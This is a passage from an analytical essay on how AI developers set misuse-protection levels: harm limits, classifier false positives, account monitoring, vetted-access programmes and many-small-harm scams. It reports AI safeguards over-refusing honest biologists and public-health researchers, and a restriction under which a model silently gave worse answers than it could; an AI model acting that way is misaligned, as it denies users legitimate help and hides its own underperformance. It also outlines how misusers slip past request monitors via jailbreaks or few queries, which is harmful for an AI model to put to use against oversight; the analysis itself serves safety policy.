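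Robust satisficing, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim has done much to develop, is less demanding. "Satisficing" is the economist Herbert Simon's word for settling for a good enough result. The developer first decides what result would be acceptable, then works out how wrong its estimates can be before each safeguard fails to achieve that result, and prefers the safeguard that tolerates the largest error. With a limit of 0.005, the safeguards are acceptable until the probability reaches 25%, so the developer's estimate of 10% could be up to 2.5 times too low. If a safeguard stopped one of the two persistent attackers, the probability could reach 50%.

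This shows a developer which estimates deserve more work, without requiring a probability for every case. Its weakness is that it measures error from a starting estimate. If 10% was little better than a guess, the true figure might be four times higher, so it is only mildly reassuring that the verdict would hold if the estimate were 2.5 times too low.

### Attackers who respond to the defence

Both rules assume that attackers' behaviour is uncertain but doesn't depend on what the developer does. Real attackers may choose their target after seeing the defences.

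*Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) criticises the formula behind several methods that American officials used to decide which infrastructure to protect against terrorists. Threat is the chance of an attack, vulnerability is the chance that an attack succeeds, and consequence is the damage it does. The criticism also applies to the harm-based calculation for language models, which has the same form except that the number of people who try replaces threat.

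Suppose a developer offers two products. Ten people a year try to misuse each one, and each person has a 1% chance of success, so the expected number of successes is 0.2 a year across both. The developer can spend its effort on one product and reduce the chance there to 0.1%, or improve both and reduce the chance to 0.6% on each.

| Choice | Expected successes if attackers stay where they are | Expected successes if they move to the weaker product |
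|---|---|---|
| Protect one product very well | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Protect both moderately | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Multiplying the three terms separately for each product favours protecting one product very well, which achieves nothing if attackers move to another. The formula goes wrong because it treats threat as independent of vulnerability, even though attackers tend to choose products that are vulnerable.

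According to the extract in SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, Cox recommends two-level models, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each defence and then chooses the defence that does best given those responses. In the example, this means comparing the figures in the right-hand column.

That column assumes that attackers know which product is weaker. In 2009, the statisticians David Rios Insua, Jesus Rios and David Banks proposed adversarial risk analysis for cases where the defender doesn't know what the attacker knows or wants. The defender models the decision as the attacker might see it, including the attacker's options, beliefs and aims, and assigns probabilities to anything uncertain. The defender then calculates how likely each attack is under each defence, and chooses the defence with the best expected result. Standard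 game theory usually assumes that both sides know much more.

A very simple version needs only the probability that attackers will move. Protecting one product well gives 0.11 expected successful attacks if they stay and 0.20 if they move, while protecting both gives 0.12 either way. Protecting both is therefore better if the probability of moving is above one in nine. A developer can often judge whether a probability is above one in nine without being able to give an exact figure.

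The cases Anthropic published suggest that, for skilled users, the probability of switching to another model is well above that level. One platform used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse, and the bird flu researcher did the work on weaker Claude models. A novice working alone may not know which model to use, though he can find out from anyone who posts a comparison.

A defence can still reduce risk when people respond by moving to a less protected product. If that product runs on a less capable model, it may help them so little that their chance of success falls anyway. Anthropic thinks this happened with the bird flu researcher. The danger comes from products that are both capable and poorly protected. Some of those may belong to other companies, and a developer's own calculation will leave those out.

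Adversarial risk analysis also requires probabilities for what attackers want and believe, which are among the hardest things to learn about them. It is most useful when the choice depends on one broad question, such as whether people will move, and least useful when it depends on the exact aims of a few unknown individuals.

### Whether uncertainty favours a harm-based standard

Supporters of harm-based standards often argue that the case for them is stronger when the attackers are unknown. A developer that designs safeguards for a particular threat has to specify an attacker, and the safeguards may fail if it picks the wrong one. A developer that aims to limit harm can give some weight to every kind of attacker it can think of, and can take a danger seriously even when few people are likely to try. Anthropic reasons this way in its February risk report. It acknowledges that chemical and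 biological attacks by terrorists have been rare and caused limited casualties, but it prioritizes biological threats with pandemic potential because their consequences would make the expected harm substantial even with few attempts.

The obvious objection is that the harm estimate depends on the same unknown numbers. The figure of 0.002 in the example came from a 10% probability, two persistent attackers and a 1% chance of success. A developer that doesn't know who its attackers are doesn't know any of these numbers, yet it has to assign them to all attackers to avoid naming a specific one.

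Uncertainty is a strong reason not to design safeguards for the most likely attacker alone, because most of the harm may come from unlikely ones. It is a much weaker reason to prefer a harm-based standard to every form of threat matching. A developer could require safeguards that withstand the 300-hour attacker instead of the 20-hour one. That standard would need no probabilities, and in the example it would prevent all the harm. But it would also place a heavy burden on honest users to guard against attackers who have a 90% chance of not existing. A harm-based calculation lets the developer weigh that burden against the risk, but the result is only as reliable as the estimates used.

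Some supporters reply that a developer can judge how much harm is possible without knowing who the attackers are, by assessing what the model enables. They argue that if the model adds almost nothing to what attackers can already do, the attackers' number and patience hardly matter. Anthropic makes this argument about its less capable models, which it says contribute little catastrophic risk even if misusers have full access to them.

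The evidence for that judgement includes a trial in which people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.7 times as high as those with only the internet, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic had set 2.8 times as the threshold for stronger safeguards, but applied them to Opus 4 anyway as a precaution.

One can also argue from capability that a single successful attack would do limited damage. Anthropic expects that chemical attacks would reach a catastrophic scale only through many smaller attacks, which would give the authorities chances to intervene. This expectation depends more on the weapon than on who uses it.

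These arguments are persuasive for weak models but fail as models improve. In the example, an attacker with full access has a 1% chance of success. If the developer knows only that between zero and 100 people try each year, it can say only that the model will cause at most one success a year on average. That bound is 50 times the harm in the worse case and exceeds every limit in the table. To say anything more useful, the developer has to estimate how many people try and how many the safeguards stop.

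Anthropic reports that its tests clearly showed its 2025 models were well below the level where they could meaningfully help a skilled person with dangerous biological research. It can't say the same of today's models, so it has put stronger safeguards on the recent ones.

A developer that can neither show its model to be harmless nor estimate who will attack it may decide to prepare for the worst case. But someone can always imagine a worse one, so a rule that limits the worst case can reject safeguards because of a scenario that hardly anyone thinks will happen. If the example includes a third case, with a probability of one in 1,000, in which 20 people persist for 300 hours, the worst case rises tenfold, from 0.02 to 0.2 successes a year, and safeguards that passed at a limit of 0.03 now fail. The expected harm rises only from 0.002 to 0.0022.

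Limiting expected harm doesn't fully solve this problem. If the third case involved 2,000 persistent attackers instead of 20, the expected harm would rise to 0.022, mostly because of a one-in-1,000 possibility. Unlikely cases add little to expected harm only if their probability shrinks faster than their size grows, and nobody has shown that this holds for misuse of language models.

Specialists disagree about whether lists of cases are too long or too short. The article in CTC Sentinel argues that many anticipated threats remain hypothetical and often reflect speculative worst cases more than demonstrated use. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) worry most about harms that analysts haven't thought of. They write that people tend to infer future risks only from past experience, and they propose systematically generating and refining catastrophic scenarios. Both complaints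 can be right, because a list can include cases that will never happen and still miss a real threat.

A developer could require every case to include a believable account of who would act, what the model would add and why existing defences would fail. That would remove cases that are merely frightening, though a skilled writer could supply such an account for almost anything. The developer could also drop every case below some probability, such as one in 1,000. This brings back the probabilities that worst-case reasoning was supposed to avoid, but judging whether a case falls below a cut-off is easier than estimating its exact probability. Experts who can't agree whether the worse case has a probability of 5% or 30% may still agree that it belongs on the list and that a group of 2,000 patient novices does not.

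## When a user's purpose cannot be seen

A developer that knew how many of its users were attackers would still have to identify them one request at a time. A question about how a virus escapes the immune system may come from someone designing a vaccine or someone planning an attack, and the wording can be identical. A safeguard that stops the attacker will therefore stop some honest users too. Honest users far outnumber attackers, so nearly all of the safeguard's mistakes affect honest users.

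### What a flag is worth

Suppose a model receives a million requests about biology, of which ten are malicious, and a classifier catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. A developer would probably be pleased with such a classifier.

| | Malicious requests | Honest requests |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 10 | 999,990 |
| Flagged | 9.5 | About 10,000 |
| Let through | 0.5 | About 990,000 |

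Only about one flag in 1,050 is correct. The general rule is Bayes' theorem. If b is the malicious share of all requests, h the share of malicious requests that the classifier catches, and f the share of honest requests that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are correct = hb / (hb + f(1 − b))

Raising h barely helps, because even if the classifier caught every malicious request, only about one flag in 1,000 would be correct. For half the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one honest request in 105,000, an error rate about a thousand times lower than 1%.

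The refusals may still be justified. If each wrongful refusal costs an honest user $5 worth of time, the 10,000 refusals cost $50,000, or about $5,300 for each malicious request stopped. That is a low price for withholding an answer that would have brought someone much closer to causing an epidemic, but a high one if the answer was in a textbook. But a developer that banned people or reported them to the police because of a single flag would punish more than a thousand innocent people for every guilty one.

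### Judging the account instead of the request

A developer can learn more from a whole conversation, or from everything an account has asked, than from a single request. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic describes a buyer in Russia who used Claude to obtain goods with military uses through intermediaries in other countries. Each request for a price quotation or a list of suppliers looked ordinary. But the buyer also used Claude to write briefings that described the purchases as a way to evade European trade controls.

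Suppose the million requests come from 10,000 accounts with 100 requests each, and one account sent all ten malicious ones. The developer acts only on accounts with at least eight flags. An honest account gets one flag on average, and fewer than one in 100,000 would reach eight by chance. The developer would catch the misuser more than 99% of the time, and about nine in ten of the accounts it acted on would belong to a misuser.

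That result assumes the classifier's mistakes fall on honest users at random, which they don't. A virologist asks about viruses all day, so a classifier that misreads one of her questions will probably misread the next. Suppose the same 10,000 wrongful flags all fall on 100 biologists, because every request they make looks suspicious. The classifier still wrongly flags 1% of honest requests, but the developer would now act on about 100 innocent accounts to catch one misuser. This is still ten times better than judging single requests, but all the wrongly accused users are biologists.

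Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, a proposal written when GPT-4 was a leading model, relies on misusers needing many requests to make up for weak monitoring. If a misuser needs 100 answers and the monitors have only a 5% chance of catching each request, the chance of catching him before he finishes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Human experts would read the most suspicious 0.1% of requests and decide whether to ban the user and inform the FBI. An honest user who made 100 requests would have roughly a 10% chance of having at least one of them read, so human review is essential to the scheme.

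The 99.4% chance of catching a misuser assumes that he needs many answers and that each request gives the monitors an independent chance to detect him. If he needs only five answers, the chance of catching him falls to 23%. If one jailbreak gets past the monitors every time, a hundred requests are no more likely to be caught than one. Redwood Research would therefore combine several different monitors, and would want a red team of biologists and language model specialists to try and fail to get even 50 varied requests past them unnoticed. It also accepts that with more than 200 misusers, someone would probably escape detection by chance. If more than three FBI investigations were open at once, it would shut down the service or make the monitoring much more reliable.

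One account can also serve many people. Anthropic investigated an account belonging to a reseller, who passed on tens of thousands of messages from more than a dozen unrelated customers within days. One customer used the account to draft a full grant application for research on relatives of the smallpox virus in about an hour. The application was about weakening a virus, and the classifiers let it through. Anthropic notes that the same knowledge would be equally useful to someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen a virus.

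Even then, reading everything may not reveal the user's purpose. Anthropic called the virus research in its first two cases dual use, meaning it could serve good or harmful ends. In *Anthropic Park*, the virologist Wain-Hobson judges the first case from the same description, but argues that the only reason to do such work today is "to threaten or do harm". The user may not know the purpose either. Anthropic gives the example of the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

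### Where to put the mistakes

A classifier usually gives each request a score, and the developer chooses the score at which it starts blocking. Lowering that cut-off blocks more malicious requests but also more honest ones. Suppose a stricter setting of the classifier above catches 99% of malicious requests instead of 95%, and wrongly flags 3% of honest ones instead of 1%. Per million requests, it stops 0.4 more malicious ones and refuses 20,000 more honest ones, which is 50,000 honest requests refused for each additional malicious one stopped. The original setting refused an average of about 1,050 for each malicious request it stopped, so a developer that looks only at averages will badly underestimate how many honest requests it must refuse to gain the last few points of protection.

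Anthropic's "safety margin" for Claude Fable 5 is a choice of this kind, since a cybersecurity request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The four groups of cyber requests described earlier show who bears the cost:

| Group | Intended treatment | Who loses honest use |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited, such as ransomware | Block everything | Defenders who need the same techniques |
| High-risk dual use, such as penetration testing | Block until Anthropic can identify people with permission | Professionals doing authorised work |
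| Low-risk dual use, such as listing publicly reachable systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction | People whose requests resemble the group above |
| Benign, such as fixing code or managing updates | Allow everything | Anyone whose request doesn't look clearly safe |

Only the last two rows are mainly about the classifier's accuracy. Anthropic says defenders regularly use some prohibited techniques, such as those for avoiding detection, but it blocks these techniques because they offer attackers much more than defenders. Even a perfect classifier would block those defenders. In the high-risk group, an authorised test and a real intrusion can look identical, because the test is designed to imitate the intrusion. Anthropic says they differ in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization", which a classifier can't determine from the request.

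A developer can reduce refusals by sorting requests better or by changing what it allows, and the two are easy to confuse. With Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, users of Anthropic's coding tool can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards, according to the company's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Part of the reduction comes from a new rule that lets the model look for software vulnerabilities but not write the code to exploit them. The announcement also describes the change as 60% fewer false positives, but this is a different measure because some interventions are correct.

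### What wrongful refusals cost

Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report provides the best measurement of the tradeoff involved in one improvement. In its test of repairs, retraining cut successful attacks from 11% to 0.53% but raised wrongful blocks in a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

Whether this was a good trade depends on how many people ask such questions. Suppose that 10,000 of the million requests are advanced biology questions like these, and that all ten malicious requests resemble the attacks in the test. The new classifier would then stop about one more malicious request and wrongly refuse 360 more honest ones. Most developers worried about an epidemic would accept that. But the refusal rate was already high for biologists, who would have had more than one in six harmless questions refused before the change. Anthropic thought it could probably undo the increase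 in wrongful refusals by training the classifier on more examples of harmless advanced biology.

The count of false positives also depends on what the developer calls harmless. In the same report, the company found that its classifiers blocked either the question or the model's answer for 72.3% of the questions in a test of practical virology. It treated this as evidence of good coverage, although the test's makers had left out some clearly hazardous information, and working virologists need to solve the kind of problems the test covers. Blocking a biology question therefore counts as an error in one test and a success in the other. Both classifications may be right, but a virologist who is refused loses the same help in either case.

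Some of the users whom AI models refuse are public health workers. In July 2026, Digital Trends relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Claude's restrictions had interfered with researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were trying to work with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. By the same account, OpenAI's executives were reluctant to have their models refuse large numbers of biology questions because public health workers and drug researchers rely on the answers. This evidence is second-hand and doesn't establish how long the interference lasted or whether it harmed any patient, but it does show that $5 is not always the right estimate for the cost of a refusal.

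When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it acknowledged that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal". Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced biology-related switches to a less capable model by about 85%, with most of the benefit going to everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork. Professionals gained much less. In the same month, Anthropic told scientists that its Fable models would continue to block professional biology and drug development queries. These queries are harder to tell from an attacker's than the questions patients and students ask.

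How a developer refuses requests also affects how much honest users are harmed. Fable 5 hands many blocked requests to a weaker model and shows the user a notice, so an honest user gets some help and knows to look elsewhere for the rest. Fortune (2026) contrasted this with a restriction on requests related to AI research, under which the model, without telling the user, gave worse answers than it could. Anthropic estimated that this restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Users who don't know that their requests were restricted can't complain, so a developer that counts complaints will conclude that its safeguard makes few mistakes.

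A ban harms an honest user much more than a refusal does, and some public figures on bans exist. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, for all reasons. It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, which is about 11% of appeals but only 0.4% of bans. If people who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, there would be around 1.2 million wrongful bans. The true number is probably much lower, because people who open fake accounts in bulk have little reason to appeal, though some honest users will also have given up without appealing. There are no comparable figures for refusals, which users can't appeal in the same way.

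### Different limits for different users

If a request doesn't reveal the user's purpose, a developer can check users' identities and employers, give those who pass more freedom, and keep strict safeguards for everyone else.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the people behind 80% of the honest biology requests would pass a check and those behind 2% of the malicious ones would. A request from someone who has passed is then 40 times less likely to be malicious, about one in four million instead of one in 100,000. If the developer removes the classifier for these users and keeps it for the rest, the results change as follows:

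| | No vetting | Vetting covers 80% of honest requests | Vetting covers 20% of honest requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest requests wrongly flagged | 10,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Malicious requests flagged | 9.5 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| Flags that are correct | 1 in 1,050 | 1 in 215 | 1 in 860 |

With wide coverage, the developer spares 8,000 honest requests and fails to stop an average of 0.2 malicious ones. Narrow coverage spares only 2,000 at the same risk, so a check that few honest people can pass is inefficient as well as unfair. This calculation leaves out that a misuser who passes gets help without any obstacle, possibly from the most capable version of the model, so his requests may do more harm than the same number from another misuser.

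Both leading developers now run programmes of this kind. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* admits that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers. The programme offers select institutions more detailed answers in dual-use areas, while still blocking anything associated with weapons. Organisations that apply through OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* and pass vetting can use the company's main models for legitimate biology. GPT-Rosalind, which refused about a third as many biological risk questions as the public model, began in April as a preview for selected business customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). Eligible organisations worldwide have been able to apply since 11 September, according to an update to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences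 research* (2026). OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a related programme for vetted developers and governments that work on defences against biological threats.

Anthropic sells the same model as Claude Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, and as Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards and is for vetted users. Its Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the American government, has enrolled its first participants. Its Cyber Verification Program so far gives defenders some less capable models with reduced cyber safeguards, and Anthropic plans to add Mythos-class models soon. Liu compares the program to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, a user's account of applying.

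Anthropic concluded from its own cases that this is the right direction. It found that a classifier "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm" in highly technical fields where nobody can reliably identify the user's intent. That seems correct for the users it investigated, whose requests were in fact scientific. But each of these programmes has to decide which accounts to trust instead of which requests to allow, and those decisions can go wrong in different ways.

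### Stolen accounts and private data

An identity check establishes who opened an account, but someone else may be using it. In one of the cyber cases, Anthropic found that attackers had stolen a company's API key, the credential that lets its software use the model, and had used it against other organisations for about three weeks. A novice with a vetted biologist's key could get advice for just as long without having to evade the relaxed safeguards. OpenAI requires customers to report suspected misuse within 24 hours, but this doesn't help until the customer suspects misuse.

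The best protection is to limit what a stolen account can be used for. If vetted users still can't get help with weapons, as OpenAI promises, a thief gains access only to the dual-use areas. Developers can also watch vetted accounts for sudden changes in subject or working hours, which is easier than judging strangers because each account has a history.

Monitoring accounts requires keeping data, but the users with the best reasons for access often need secrecy, for example to protect patients' records or unpublished results. Misusers value secrecy too, and the platform that served dozens of life scientists in places where Anthropic doesn't offer its models ran their requests through a service that retained no data. Redwood Research would tell users that queries to powerful models aren't private. Anthropic is trying a compromise for businesses, in which the records stay in the customer's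 own cloud storage and the customer's staff do any human review by default. This should work well for a bank with one dishonest employee, but it offers less protection when the customer is the misuser, as that platform was.

Developers also can't do some checks quickly. On 12 June 2026, the American Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* reports that the company cut off every user because it couldn't reliably verify nationality in real time. Anthropic has since restored access. A classifier's errors affect legitimate users too, for the same reason that the developer can't tell users apart.

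### Who gets in, and who decides

OpenAI's form asks an applicant to confirm that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls against dishonest insiders and a named person who oversees access. The applicant must also agree to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim over misuse of the applicant's credentials, unless it is a government body that the law forbids to do so. A pharmaceutical company already meets these requirements, but a university laboratory with a professor and three students may not, and it would struggle to separate duties among so few people. Redwood Research suggests charging perhaps five times the normal price for the biology service, which would pay for the monitoring but would also exclude small laboratories like this one.

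Access can also depend on where a user works. Mythos 5.1 is so far available only to some American organisations, although Anthropic says it is working with the government to admit foreign ones. *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a complaint on OpenAI's user forum, argues that ordinary academics outside the major centres, in Brazil for example, get blanket refusals while selected institutions get scientific help. One complaint can't show how common this is, and OpenAI has since opened GPT-Rosalind to applicants worldwide. But outbreaks often begin far from the institutions that can most easily qualify for access.

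The developer also decides who counts as legitimate. OpenAI may suspend or end access in its "sole discretion", without a refund, and may change the terms by posting new ones online. Some discretion is unavoidable, since a company that suspects an attack can't wait for a hearing. But a laboratory that has built a project around the model could lose access without learning why. In *Anthropic report*, the physician Gounder (2026) points out the opposite danger, that no law required Anthropic's blocks. A developer is therefore free to be too strict or too lenient in deciding which scientists to trust.

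Developers could reduce both problems without losing the ability to act quickly. They could publish the criteria for access, decide applications by a deadline, explain their decisions when that wouldn't help an attacker, and let an outside body hear appeals. They could also let a university or a national biosafety authority vouch for small laboratories that can't meet corporate requirements by themselves. This would spread the work of vetting and bring the programmes closer to the wide coverage their benefit depends on.

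### A limit on wrongful refusal

A developer can meet any harm limit by refusing every question about biology. It can avoid all wrongful refusals by having no safeguards. An acceptable protection level therefore needs two numbers, the harm limit T and a limit on wrongful refusal, w:

added harm ≤ T, and share of honest requests refused ≤ w

A single average across all users isn't enough for w. In the earlier example, the classifier met a limit of 1% even when every wrongful flag fell on the same 100 biologists. The developer should apply the limit to each group that depends on the model, such as patients, students, virologists and security testers, and may reasonably set it higher for some groups than for others. It should also count a ban as much worse than a refusal, and a refusal as worse than an answer from a weaker model. A developer can measure all this by asking working scientists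 to write questions from their own work that week and counting how many it blocks, including those its policy blocks on purpose.

When wrongful refusals lead to deaths, the harm calculation should include those deaths too. Suppose a stricter classifier prevents one expected death a year from misuse but causes two by slowing research on outbreaks. The classifier would bring the developer closer to meeting T but leave the public worse off.

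The two limits can conflict. Suppose T requires the developer to catch 98% of malicious requests, and w allows it to refuse 2% of honest ones. The classifier's original setting catches only 95% of malicious requests, while the stricter setting refuses 3% of honest ones. A developer with only a harm limit would choose the stricter setting, and nobody outside would learn how many honest requests it refused. If both limits are in writing, the developer has to build a better classifier, vet more of its honest users, withhold the ability from the public model, or say openly which limit it will relax.

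## Small harms in large numbers

Most examples so far have concerned a catastrophe that may never happen. But people already use AI models to run scams, write simple malware, make sexual images of people without their consent, and prepare attacks on a single person or school. These acts each harm far fewer people than an epidemic would, but they are much more common, and helping with most of them requires no rare expertise.

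### What the models contributed

The FBI counted AI-related scams separately for the first time in its report on online crime in 2025. It received 22,364 such complaints, with losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Scammers use AI to create fake profiles, cloned voices and identity documents. Criminals could already make these with more time and money, so nobody knows how much of the $893 million the victims would have lost anyway. The FBI counted complaints that referred to AI and warned that the total could be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. It confirmed that AI had played a part in $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams.

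The model's part is much clearer with Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which gained the ability to edit pictures in late December 2025. In *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, Seck and Maier (2026) describe users creating very large numbers of sexualised fake images of women and girls and sharing them directly on X. The Record puts the number of intimate images made without consent in the millions. Grok produced the images itself, so the argument has been about who should have prevented this. Very large platforms in the EU must assess the risks of a new feature before they launch it, and European regulators opened investigations into X almost immediately.

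In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's automated tools and human investigators had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account, and the company had banned it. CBS News' *OpenAI sued by families of school shooting victims in Canada's Tumbler Ridge* reports that the company considered telling the police but saw no credible risk of serious physical harm. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police.

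ChatGPT's role in this attack is disputed. Victims' families allege that it deepened the shooter's fixation on violence, but as of April the public still didn't know what the shooter's second account contained (Mother Jones, *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting*, 2026). The parties also disagree about why OpenAI didn't call the police. Suits filed by September allege that the company's global affairs team overruled advice to do so, which OpenAI denies (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). British Columbia has since sued the company too (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026).

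More direct evidence comes from a mass shooting at Florida State University. Chat logs obtained by Mother Jones show that the defendant received tactical advice from ChatGPT just before he opened fire. We can't tell from the logs whether he would have attacked without it.

### Why the standard for catastrophes does not carry over

In arguing for its biological safeguards, Anthropic assumes that a novice needs dozens of answers over several weeks. But a sexual image takes one request, and a scam message may take one or two. The harm can follow within hours, and a developer that repairs its safeguards the next day is then too late to protect the victim.

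Anthropic has forecast that effective universal jailbreaks would be public on at most one day in five to ten. Suppose people would make 10,000 abusive images a day with an unprotected image model. If its safeguards failed on one day in ten, people would still make 365,000 a year, and more if they saved their requests for the days when the safeguards were down. The same failures might give only occasional help to someone who needs months of continuing advice on a weapon.

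Cost is no obstacle either. In 2023, OpenAI charged $0.002 for 750 words from GPT-3.5 Turbo (Anderljung and Hazell, *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, 2023). At that price, a scammer could generate 100 million 750-word messages for $200,000. If one message in a thousand deceived someone, 100,000 people would be deceived. Older and weaker models can write such messages, so a capability threshold designed for biological weapons would not trigger any protection against these scams.

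Many harmless requests look like malicious ones. Anderljung and Hazell point out that a phishing message, which tricks someone into giving up secrets, can read much like a marketing email. As with biology questions, honest requests far outnumber malicious ones, so a developer that blocked nearly every suspicious request would mostly refuse honest users.

Simple malware is easier to separate from ordinary work, though the boundary is still awkward. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers should always block requests to write, improve or debug malware, but it allows people to take existing malware apart to see how it works, because defenders do this routinely. The classifiers also cover phishing that delivers malware but not scams that only ask for money, so they can treat two equally deceptive emails differently because only one has a malicious attachment.

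### Whether small harms count as much as one disaster

If 100,000 people each lose $500 to scams that a model made possible, the total loss is $50 million. That is slightly less than the value American agencies place on preventing four deaths. A one-in-1,000 yearly chance of $50 billion in damage has the same expected cost. In the harm-based sum, the scams and the possible disaster would count equally against the harm limit.

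There is a good case for treating the scams and the disaster equally. A victim who loses $500 is no better off because the other 99,999 lost their money on different days. The scams are also certain, while the disaster will probably not happen. A dollar total may understate the harm, since $500 can buy a month's food for a poor family.

Without such a rule, a developer could allow any amount of harm as long as each harm was small. The FBI's figure of $893 million for these scams is not far below the $1 billion threshold in California's definition of catastrophic risk. But the version of that definition in the state's whistleblower law requires the damage to come from a single incident. The scams would not have met it even if one company's model had been used in all of them and the total had been twice as high.

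One argument against treating many small harms like one disaster of the same total size is that small harms are easier to recover from. A bank can refund a $500 loss, and the victim's family, employer and local police are still there to help. A disaster can overwhelm hospitals and insurers when people need them most. This is one reason some regulators require accidents that would kill ten times as many people to be more than ten times as rare. A developer can also tighten its safeguards after the first thousand scams, but it may not get that chance with an epidemic.

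A fixed limit on the total also penalises popular products. A service with ten times as many users will have roughly ten times as many scams, even if its safeguards are equally good. The total benefit to its honest users will also be about ten times as large. A rate per million users is therefore fairer for comparing developers, but it can stay the same while the number of victims grows tenfold.

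These arguments justify a stricter limit for disasters, but not ignoring small harms. A developer could include both in its total expected harm and set an additional limit on how often a very large event may happen. For both, it should count only the harm its model adds. If three-quarters of the scams in the example would have happened anyway, the model's share is $12.5 million.

The harm from sexual images doesn't fit into this sum because it has no sensible monetary value. A developer could invent one, but the result would depend almost entirely on that choice. It makes more sense to set a separate limit on the number of victims for each kind of harm that people can't reasonably put a price on.

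### Limits based on observed incidents

When misuse is common, a developer can measure whether its safeguards work instead of relying on experts' guesses. If it finds 400 independent cases in a typical month, chance alone will typically move the count by about 20, so a fall to 300 after a change in the safeguards would be hard to explain by chance. The developer could also introduce the change for half of its accounts first and compare the two halves. Neither method would work for deliberately caused epidemics, because attacks are so rare that years without one reveal very little about the safeguards.

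Counting confirmed cases is not enough, because the developer finds only some of them. If c is the number of confirmed cases, d the share of all cases that it finds, and N the number of users, then

estimated rate of misuse = c / (d × N)

Suppose the developer of a service with 50 million users confirms 300 scams in a month, and an audit suggests that it finds 30% of them. That implies about 1,000 scams, or 20 per million users. If the limit is 10 per million, the developer has to strengthen its safeguards. If it confirms 150 scams the next month and still finds 30%, the rate has fallen to 10 per million, which meets the limit. But if scammers have learned to hide and the developer now finds only 15%, there were still about 1,000 scams. The developer therefore has to keep measuring d, the share of scams it finds, or it may conclude that its safeguards are working when scammers are only hiding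 better.

Many cases go uncounted. A scam victim sees the message but usually can't tell what wrote it. Someone may never learn that classmates are passing round a fake image of her, and police may never see an attacker's chats with a model. A developer has no records of what people do with a downloaded model on their own computers.

The Consumer Federation of America has tried to correct for unreported fraud. According to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), it estimates that Americans lost $148.2 billion in 2025, over seven times what people reported to the FBI. It estimates losses to AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, also about seven times the FBI's figure. The federation therefore seems to have assumed that people report AI-enabled scams about as often as other scams. That may be too optimistic, because a victim can report a scam without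 knowing it involved AI.

The average loss in the complaints to the FBI is almost $40,000. People who lose $500 probably often don't bother to report it, so the thousands of small scams that a model makes easy to run may be the most undercounted in official figures. Next year's count could also rise simply because more victims recognise a cloned voice.

One moral objection to learning from incidents is that somebody has to be harmed before the developer learns anything. Few people would accept any permitted number of child abuse images. A developer can still count these failures, but should investigate each one, even if the total is low. Violent attacks are too rare for monthly statistics, so the developer would have to count warning signs, such as accounts that return after a ban, and check how well those signs predict real danger.

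### Where the bar is now

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers video and audio as well as pictures. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban is strictest for tools made for this purpose. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies it to a general image tool only if the forbidden output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the tool lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent that output and to correct misuse that people observe or report. Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority said of the measure, "This is not a strict prohibition" (Soares,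 2026, *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*).

This test combines several of the approaches to setting a protection level. It starts from the harm to prevent and requires no estimate of how many people will try to cause it. It also implies a class of attacker, because providers must account for foreseeable ways of bypassing their safeguards that need no significant technical modification. That class includes people who only type requests, but probably not those who retrain the model. The regulation's introductory text, which guides its interpretation, also ties adequacy to the state of the art, much as FAR.AI's minimum standard relies on what other developers already do.

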